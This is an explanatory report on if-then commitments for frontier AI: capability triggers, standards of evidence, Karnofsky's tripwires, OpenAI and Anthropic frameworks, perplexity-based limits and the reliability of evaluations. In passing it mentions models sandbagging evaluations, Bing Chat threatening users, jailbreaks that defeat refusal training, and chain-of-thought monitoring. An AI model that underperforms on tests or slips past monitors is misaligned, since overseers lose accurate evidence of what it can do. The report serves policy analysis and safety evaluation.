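# If-then commitments for AI: agreeing on safeguards before the evidence is clear

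## What an if-then commitment is and what problem it is meant to solve

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model has a specified dangerous capability, specified safeguards must be in place, and the developer must delay release or further development until they are. AI companies began to publish such commitments in 2023, mostly about capabilities that no model had yet shown, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The commitments address the problem that clear evidence of a danger tends to arrive late.

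AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public open to serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit on AI safety, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Waiting is especially problematic with catastrophic risks, because the only conclusive data might be the catastrophe itself. Testing models before release is of limited help. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one, or after further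 improvements.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a demand for proof can make all this worse. The paper responds to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, many of them made during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and asked for an approach grounded in empirical evidence. The paper accepts that policy needs evidence but objects to setting the standard of proof too high when the evidence itself is lopsided. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft patched the product and never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also study harms more when they are easy to measure. A clean record can mislead too. The space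 shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings.

The paper also makes a historical argument. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic steps. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". These examples show how useful such a demand can be to people who profit from delay, but they show less about AI. By 1965 the statistical case against cigarettes was already strong, and the industry was disputing evidence that existed. For the worst risks from AI there is little such evidence to dispute,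 and a sceptic can ask for more in good faith.

Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, through duties such as registering large models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. They argue that limited evidence may justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. They list fifteen such measures. The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because it leaves regulators with more and more test results and no agreement on which results should change anything.

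Under an if-then commitment, testing starts now and costs comparatively little, while the costly restriction applies only if a test produces the specified result. A 2024 essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, recommended the approach to advocates of evidence-based policy because no restriction applies until there is evidence for it, and until then a company need only have a plan and test its models regularly. The essay added that some of those advocates had asked for a "blueprint" matching possible conditions to policy responses. Casper and colleagues found that request too vague to work with. The usefulness of a blueprint depends largely on the conditions and responses it specifies.

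### The five parts

The usual statement of an if-then commitment comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs: if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to ensure this. Without the promise to delay, the commitment has no consequence when a model gains the capability before the safeguards are ready. When writing or judging such a commitment, it helps to divide it into five parts.

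1. The trigger is the capability, or the measurement standing in for it, that sets off the response. Companies also say "capability threshold" or "tripwire".
2. The standard of evidence fixes how sure anyone has to be. The response may start only when tests show that the capability is present, or it may start as soon as tests can no longer show that it is absent.
3. The response is the set of safeguards, together with the delay or pause that applies while they are missing.
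4. The decider is whoever rules that the evidence does or does not meet the standard. This could be a chief executive, a board, an outside auditor or a regulator.
5. Enforcement is whatever makes the promise costly to break, from embarrassment to law.

Other documents divide these commitments into different parts. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal from which much of this work descends, lists limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and by "response" it mainly means being ready to pause when protections cannot catch up. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses four components, including risk assessment and risk mitigation. This report lists the standard of evidence and the decider separately because a company can describe its trigger in fine detail and still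 leave open how much doubt it will tolerate and who decides.

### Karnofsky's example

Karnofsky works through one commitment at length, about models that could advise people on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make a given weapon of this kind, and even fewer have both the expertise and the desire to use it. A human expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at pictures of the work. If a model could do the same, anyone with access to it could get that coaching, and the scarcity of expertise would no longer protect the public. Karnofsky presents this as a hypothesis, and in 2024 thought the best models probably lacked this ability.

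The trigger in the example is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Several of these terms are vague, and the primer's notes clarify some of them. The actor would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. A substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. Karnofsky leaves open what counts as catastrophic, but offers the losses from Covid-19 as one point of reference.

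The response has two parts because there are two ways around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A user may "jailbreak" the model by finding a pattern of dialogue that defeats the training. Or someone may obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and undo the training. So the developer must deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

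Ideally, researchers would test whether a model had reached the trigger by giving determined novices basic equipment and the model, giving a control group the same equipment without the model, and comparing how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, because success would produce a weapon. Karnofsky therefore describes substitutes. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with harmless materials, though this is slow and expensive. They can put a human expert in the model's place and see at which steps advice makes the most difference. Or they can ask the model questions that are easier than the real task, which was the most common method in 2024, and argue that a model that does badly on them could hardly stand in for an expert.

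A model that fails the easy questions is probably not dangerous in this way, but one that passes them may or may not be, and models keep improving. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, said in a February 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, that for almost every threat under discussion it was becoming harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. Karnofsky allows for this with a buffer, so that the response starts when tests suggest the trigger is near, before anyone has shown that the model has reached it.

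The example is less informative about the last two parts, who decides and how the commitment is enforced. Karnofsky notes that two companies' policies brought their boards into key decisions and stated an intention to commission outside audits. He expects the whole approach to depend in the long run on qualified auditors and regulation.

### Where the idea came from

According to Painter, METR worked out the core of the proposal in early 2023, with advice from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others. METR, then called ARC Evals, published it on 26 September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", where scaling means making AI systems more capable. METR thanked Christiano for much of the intellectual content and Karnofsky and Painter for help with framing. It also said that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, and that it did not intend them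 to replace regulation.

A week earlier Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, had published the first company policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same year, described a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.) OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, and sixteen companies promised similar documents at a summit in Seoul that May. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and finds that all of them include provisions on accountability and on updating the policy.

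Karnofsky's primer gave these documents a common description that fits government rules as well as company promises. The phrase is older, and Karnofsky credits it to another paper. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) had already urged companies to "promptly lay out if-then commitments" to cover the period until regulation was complete.

### The central claim, and the objection to it

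People can agree to an if-then commitment while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that the next generation of models could coach a novice through making a weapon, and another thinks the chance is 1%. They will not agree on whether to restrict AI today. But both can sign an if-then commitment, because the first expects it to bring real safeguards soon and the second expects it to require only some testing. METR's first argument for the proposal was that it appeals to both camps. Painter argues that people who think the dangers are remote or bogus have no reason to be upset, because if they are right, the policy will require no intervention. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments and call for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones".

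The parties must still agree that the capability, if it came, would justify the safeguards. Most people would probably agree that a commercial chatbot should be kept from giving a terrorist expert help. They might not agree on safeguards for a model whose weights the developer wants to publish. Anyone could then strip out the protections, so the only adequate response may be to withhold the weights, which would mean giving up large benefits to research and innovation. Karnofsky treats this case as unsettled, and adds that if-then commitments do not suit every risk. They work best where prevention is feasible and the harm would come in a few discrete catastrophes. Harms that build up over many small incidents may be better handled by watching for them and reacting.

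A more basic worry is that the evaluations may not be accurate enough. METR makes sufficient accuracy a condition of its promise that development will halt if dangerous capabilities appear and continue if they do not. Without that accuracy, the two people in the example will disagree about the same ambiguous test result. The one who thought the danger was close will say the model has reached the trigger, and the other will say it has not. On this view, the commitment has postponed their disagreement about the danger and turned it into one about the test result.

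Critics who thought the danger was close quickly raised a version of this concern. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil objected that responsible scaling policies let development continue until auditors have clear evidence that models already have dangerous capabilities, and that they let the company decide how much risk to accept. The second objection was valid for any voluntary policy, but whether the first applies depends on how the policy is written. METR had asked for limits that mark where further scaling is, or "strongly might be", unsafe, and a commitment written that way need not wait for clear evidence. METR also worried about the opposite problem, that tests sensitive enough to catch early warning signs might constantly raise false alarms.

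*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how the dispute might go. The post imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if, among other things, an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It then says that companies should pause because AI models have done or nearly done everything on its list, though it concedes that this is debatable. The list was written with hindsight, so the post doesn't test any promise that a company made. But two honest people could disagree about whether a system's behaviour looks deceptive, and counting things that models have only nearly done gives them more room to disagree.

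Developers have since applied if-then commitments to real test results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a trigger had been crossed, and added safeguards as a precaution. Nobody had yet shown whether the models had reached the triggers, but the commitments were meant to have developers act without that proof.

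## Choosing and wording the trigger

The trigger for a commitment on AI-assisted bioweapons could be how much a model would raise the risk of an attack, whether it can coach a novice, its score on a test of laboratory knowledge, or how much computing power went into training it. In general, each of these is easier to measure than the one before it but less closely tied to the danger.

### Harm, capability, score or input

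A trigger based on harm addresses what people actually care about. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quotes an early example from Anthropic's policy, which applied when access to a model "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". This wording covers everything that affects the risk, including society's defences. For example, if every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders, a model that could coach a novice in making a biological weapon might add much less risk. But no test measures the risk of catastrophe, so somebody has to estimate it, usually the company that wants to release the model. That company can lower the estimate by being optimistic about other people's defences.

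The estimate also needs a baseline. Anthropic's wording measured the increase against "today's baseline", such as access to search engines and textbooks. "Today" could mean the day Anthropic wrote the policy or the day it runs the test. If it means the day of the test, the baseline may include last year's chatbots. Each new model then adds only a little to what people already have, and a long series of these small additions might never set off the trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses this in its biological trigger by using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

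Companies mostly name capabilities instead. Testers can look for a capability in the model itself, without estimating how many terrorists there are or what they would do. But a model tested with poor tools and careless instructions will appear weaker than it is, which benefits a developer who would rather not find the capability. The model may also distort the result by performing differently in an evaluation than it would under real conditions, which OpenAI's framework calls "sandbagging". Capability triggers also miss dangers that nobody thought to name.

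A test score leaves less room for argument about whether a model has reached the trigger, because it either scores 80 percent on a fixed set of questions or it doesn't. But it is hard to know what 80 percent means, especially when the questions are easier than the dangerous task. Developers can also train models on material that resembles the test, and once every new model passes, the trigger no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. Averaging many tests into an index delays this problem, but an index has no natural units. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* likens the index published by the research group Epoch AI to IQ, because the statistical model behind it determines the spacing of the scores, so equal steps may not be equal gains in ability. Anyone who proposes a trigger at 150 rather than 140 needs a separate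 argument about what models at 150 can do.

The most common trigger on an input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, this is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the 10^25 threshold at which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, and so can respond before the capability exists.

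Compute is a poor guide to danger, however, because developers keep learning to do more with less of it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee's personal view that such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Even a limit on compute needs a definition that people can dispute. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies spend on improving AI, so they have to define which work counts. Their definition must still work when companies relabel what they do. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, including safety research, so they accept a more complicated one to exclude that research.

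### Karnofsky's tripwires

In his sketch, Karnofsky tries to tie capability triggers more firmly to harm and to tests. By December 2024 three companies had published fairly detailed triggers but had explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, does not fault the companies for this, since thorough research might have taken years while the models kept improving. He offers five criteria for a good trigger, or "tripwire".

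There must be a plausible account of how a model with the capability would add to the risks society already faces. The safeguards must be hard to put in place, because a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems at all plausible, without an if-then commitment. The potential damage must be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, after allowing for how people would respond. AI-assisted fraud might not meet this standard, since early cases could lead banks to improve fraud detection before losses became too large. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon, which for Karnofsky mostly means something at least some human experts can already do.

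The remaining criterion is that the description should be definite enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passes might still be harmless in practice, because a controlled test differs from real-world conditions. But there would be no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. Because limit evals are slow and costly, testers can also use them as a reference for designing cheaper tests. If passing the limit eval requires a certain skill, testers can check for that skill alone, and a model that lacks it has probably not reached the tripwire.

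The sketch proposes six tripwires, each with an outline of the hardest feasible test.

| What the model could do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Advise a nonexpert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty with the model's help |
| Bring several moderately resourced state weapons programmes up to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take the best experts |
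| Bring a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations up to the level of the top intelligence services | Cyber specialists use the model to attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws | Researchers who hunt for such flaws get early access and see whether they find many more |
| Dramatically lower the cost of changing people's views or votes | Persuasion experts build an AI campaign and compare its cost per changed vote with that of older methods |
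| Do all the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress compared with 2022–2024 | The model attempts real research tasks, and the developer watches for faster progress |

The second test has a precedent. In the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information, to see how easily such weapons might spread.

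Karnofsky does not think the case for all six tripwires is equally strong, and it is probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires than for some of the others. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and annual losses in the tens of billions would require such attacks to become far more common without defenders catching up. Persuasion is on the list partly because researchers know how to measure it, having already studied what it costs to change a vote by television advertising or canvassing. Yet Karnofsky adds that the best response to a highly persuasive model might be to let everyone use it, so that people who break the rules gain no advantage. Persuasion may therefore be easy to test but not yet ready to use as a trigger, because a commitment that might end in either a strict prohibition or general permission does not commit anyone to much.

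### Reading the wordings closely

Karnofsky complained that the companies' triggers left a lot of room for interpretation, citing phrases such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance". The sketch's own first tripwire is more exact, but two honest readers could still apply several of its words differently. Those words are in italics in this paraphrase. The tripwire concerns a person with a college education, a *moderate* amount of time and money, and no *deep relevant* expertise. It is crossed if a model can advise this person *as effectively as* a human expert could, giving them a *substantial* chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could *plausibly* be *catastrophically* damaging.

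The figures in Karnofsky's primer ($50,000, six months and 10 percent) make the trigger much more specific, but it is still unclear whether a biology graduate has deep relevant expertise, or whether the $50,000 must also pay for a laboratory that the person could borrow. The 10 percent might refer to the average novice or to the ablest and most determined, who is presumably the greater worry.

A trial gives testers only a rough estimate of the percentage. Suppose 20 novices attempt a harmless substitute task with the model's help and three succeed. That is 15 percent, which is above the threshold, but with so few people a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 percent. Someone must also judge whether the substitute was as hard as making the weapon.

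OpenAI's corresponding trigger, which it calls High, doesn't specify a success rate. It applies when a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent would triple the danger from that person. One could well call that help meaningful, but 3 percent is far short of Karnofsky's 10 percent. Whether the same model would meet both triggers therefore depends on how common such novices are, which neither definition includes.

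OpenAI's Critical trigger for cybersecurity has more loose words. It has two conditions, either of which is enough, and one involves zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model meets this condition if it can find such flaws and develop working exploits on its own "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and several of those quoted words are open to dispute.

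| Phrase | A reading that is easier to meet | A reading that is harder to meet |
|---|---|---|
| "**tool-augmented** model" | The model may use any attack software that OpenAI could connect to it | The model has ordinary programming tools |
| "**functional** zero-day exploits" | The attack works on a copy of the system in a laboratory | The attack works on the live system with its defences running |
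| "of **all severity levels**" | The exploits range from minor to grave when taken together | The model finds the full range in each system |
| "**many**" | A dozen | Hundreds, or a large share of those in use |
| "**hardened**" | Up to date, with the usual protections switched on | Watched over by a skilled security team |
| "real-world **critical** systems" | Operating systems and browsers that hospitals and power companies use | The equipment that controls a power grid |
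| "without human **intervention**" | People choose the targets and set up the work | People give one instruction and then leave the model alone |

Someone who chose the middle column throughout and someone who chose the right-hand column could look at the same test results and reach opposite conclusions, without either of them being unreasonable. A great deal depends on the choice. OpenAI's stated response to a Critical capability is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. (The company had to apply this wording to its Astra model in 2026.)

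OpenAI's Critical trigger for AI self-improvement looks more exact than the cyber trigger, but parts of it are also open to dispute. One version is met if a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, or about four weeks. Companies would find it harder to agree on what counts as a generation than to measure the time. Because the speed-up must last for several months, AI would have been transforming the company's research for months before anyone could confirm it, and OpenAI itself labels the measure a lagging indicator. The framework therefore adds an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but that phrase is as debatable as anything in the cyber trigger. Anthropic later changed its own triggers for AI research.

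A drafter can narrow these gaps but not close them. They could list 20 named systems and define "many" as working exploits in any five, or describe three imaginary test results and state which would meet the trigger. Five out of 20 is arbitrary, and a model that broke into only three power grids would still be alarming. But an arbitrary number may be more useful than an accurate but vague adjective, because everyone can check whether the number has been reached.

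### Pachocki's perplexity limits

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed going much further in that direction. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should track their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and agree on shared limits based partly on that measure.

A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Call the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Then

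log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which multiply to 1/64. The log-perplexity is (ln 64)/3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better predictions give lower numbers, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. They measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before the training that turns it into an assistant.

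Pachocki chose this number because he thinks prompting and later training mostly bring out abilities that pretraining has already put there. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores OpenAI published in support. GPT-3.5, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more such capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

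Karnofsky's approach doesn't handle this problem well, because a list of tripwires cannot include a capability that nobody has foreseen. A limit on perplexity would apply to a model whatever it turned out to be able to do, but a perplexity score doesn't show which danger to prepare for. Pachocki himself says it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores, so nobody could have used the scores alone to choose between guarding against hackers and guarding against bioweapons.

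The proposal still has the form of an if-then commitment. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

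Pachocki concedes that perplexity compares poorly across companies and misses gains from reasoning at run time. One problem with comparison is that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes N in the formula. If another company's model gave the passage above the same overall probability of 1/64 but divided it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though its prediction was no better. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out on the day of the proposal, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard, and in principle they are right, because one can use the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

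Choosing the text to score models on is harder. OpenAI used its own held-out code, and Anthropic also used its own code. A shared limit would need a shared passage that no company had trained on, and someone trustworthy to keep it secret.

The omission of reasoning at run time is more serious. Recent models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies teach them to do this mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Both the training and the reasoning happen after the measurement. Kaplan (2026) made this a central objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply in December. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the figures. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capability, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876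 but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Other models show the same problem. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, on the same published scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity despite almost three years of progress between them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much capability improves when perplexity stays the same, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over neatly, particularly once companies had put all their effort into improvements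 the cap didn't restrict.

Kaplan expects that shift of effort and thinks it could make matters worse, because reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also change a model's score by altering how they train or test it. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that a company could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, but agreed that a company could trivially sabotage its model's score on a known set of text. Both thought that a limit on pretraining alone could not be enough. Pachocki's wording, "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", allows for measures besides perplexity, and most of the difficulty now lies in those.

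Models can also reach a fixed numerical threshold much sooner than its drafters expected. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one.

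### Arguing early or arguing late

People with quite different ideas of "many" could accept the wording of OpenAI's cyber trigger when the company wrote it, and their disagreement comes out only when a model breaks into some critical systems. By then the company has spent heavily on the model, and rivals may be about to release theirs.

With a perplexity trigger, most of the argument happens before companies set the limit. If they had agreed on the text, the unit and a limit of 0.70, a model at 0.69 would be past the limit and there would be little to discuss. But they would first have to agree on 0.70, and critics attacked the whole idea within hours of its publication.

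It is probably better to argue over the limit while no finished model is waiting on the result. Even then, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a stake in the outcome, since they know their own curves and can guess which company a given limit would stop first. An exact limit may also be wrong, as the case of o3 and GPT-4.5 suggests. To correct it, the companies would have to reopen the agreement, which would give a company that simply disliked the limit a chance to loosen it.

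A single commitment can use an easy measurement to decide when to test and a capability to decide which safeguards apply. A developer might promise to repeat its capability evaluations whenever log-perplexity had fallen by 0.02, which at the recent pace would mean about every seven weeks. It would also have to promise tests on fixed dates, because reinforcement learning can add abilities without changing perplexity. Seven weeks is too short for most laboratory trials with human novices, so many rounds would have to rely on quicker tests, followed by a limit eval when a model passed them.

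## Deciding how much evidence pulls the trigger

Suppose a developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Its newest model does well on tests of that ability, but nobody yet knows whether it could really coach a novice. The commitment's standard of evidence determines what the developer must do in the meantime.

A rule-in standard requires safeguards only once tests have shown that the capability is present, while a rule-out standard requires them as soon as tests can no longer show that it is absent. The choice of standard makes no difference for a model that is plainly weak or plainly dangerous. For the many models in between, the developer can carry on as before under a rule-in standard but must apply the safeguards under a rule-out standard.

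Some policies use cut-offs of both kinds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on testing that accompanied the model in May 2025, describes virology tasks on which a score below 50 percent ruled the capability out and a score above 80 percent ruled it in. Scores in between called for further evaluation. With five attempts at each task, Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. When a policy has two cut-offs, the standard that applies depends on what the developer does with a model that scores between them while further evaluation goes on. A developer that releases such a model with its ordinary safeguards is in effect following a rule-in standard.

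A rule-out standard also has to specify how much doubt is acceptable. Tests cannot reliably rule out a capability, and Karnofsky acknowledges in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that they will probably never rule one out completely. Requiring certainty would therefore put every model, including weak ones, under the strictest safeguards. A usable standard sets a probability, such as 5 percent, below which the developer may treat the capability as absent.

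### Why failing is more informative than passing

Most capability evaluations are easier than the dangerous task, so failing one is good evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing is only weak evidence that the model could do the task. A model that correctly answers every exam question about virology might still be unable to tell from a photograph why a novice's cell culture died.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that when evaluators cannot get a model to do well on substitute tasks, developers implicitly assume it is unlikely to have the dangerous capability. That assumption is reasonable when the substitute is a necessary step towards the real task, but less so when a model could skip the step or get help with it from another tool.

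One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 shows how one-sided the evidence can be. The biosecurity group SecureBio wrote questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, as a rough substitute for questions about new weapons. Anthropic expected that a model that did badly could not help with creative weapons work, but it did not know what score should count as a pass. SecureBio's researchers guessed that human experts would score about 10 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had scored 41 percent, and Opus 4 scored 45 percent. Anthropic treated the small difference as weak evidence against a jump in ability. It also warned that comparing each model with the one before could hide that models were gradually crossing the threshold.

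Harder tests would make a pass more informative, but they take much longer. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It said it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests alone could not show that the risk was high. It called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

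### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the two standards apply to this kind of evidence. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance, before testing, of having the capability. Models with the capability pass the tests 95 percent of the time. Models without it still pass 40 percent of the time, because the tests are easier than the real task. For 1,000 such models, the average results would be as follows.

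| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Lacks the capability | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

Of the 510 models that pass, 190 have the capability, so a pass raises the probability from 20 percent to about 37 percent. Of the 490 that fail, only 10 have it, so a fail lowers the probability to about 2 percent.

A rule-in standard that requires 90 percent confidence never triggers the response, because no result of these tests raises the probability that a model is dangerous above 37 percent. All 200 dangerous models would be released with ordinary safeguards. The developer could test every model, publish every score and fully keep this commitment without ever having to add safeguards.

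A rule-out standard that tolerates 5 percent doubt triggers the response for every model that passes, which is 510 of the 1,000 models. It catches 190 of the 200 dangerous models, but the other 320 alarms, about 63 percent, are false. Someone who cares mostly about catching dangerous models will find this acceptable, but someone who has to pay for the alarms may not.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the evidence from a test result in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. In this example, a fail provides about 3.6 bits and a pass about 1.2. Kaur's main point is that the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between how often the test flags capable models and how often it flags incapable ones. If both kinds of model passed 90 percent of the time, neither a pass nor a fail would provide any evidence.

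### How reliable the tests are

Developers seldom know the two pass rates that the example takes as known. To measure how often a capable model passes, they need a reference model that certainly has the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models, but almost none report the models' scores. It may be impossible to build one for a capability that no model has yet shown. The nearest substitute might be a human expert who gives advice in the model's place, as in the experiments Karnofsky describes.

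Weak elicitation, or testing a model below its best, makes capable models pass less often. If their true pass rate in the example were 60 percent instead of 95, a model that failed would still have a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, well above the 5 percent limit. Testers who still assumed a 95 percent rate would clear 80 of the 200 dangerous models instead of 10.

There is good evidence that this happens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines one cause, the limit testers set on how much text a model may read and write while working on a problem. The researchers, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models far larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to scores on FrontierMath, a set of very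 hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens produced a similar gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

The gains varied greatly by subject. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that already had a large budget, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. But newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a developer that keeps the same budget from year to year may underestimate each new model by more than it underestimated the last.

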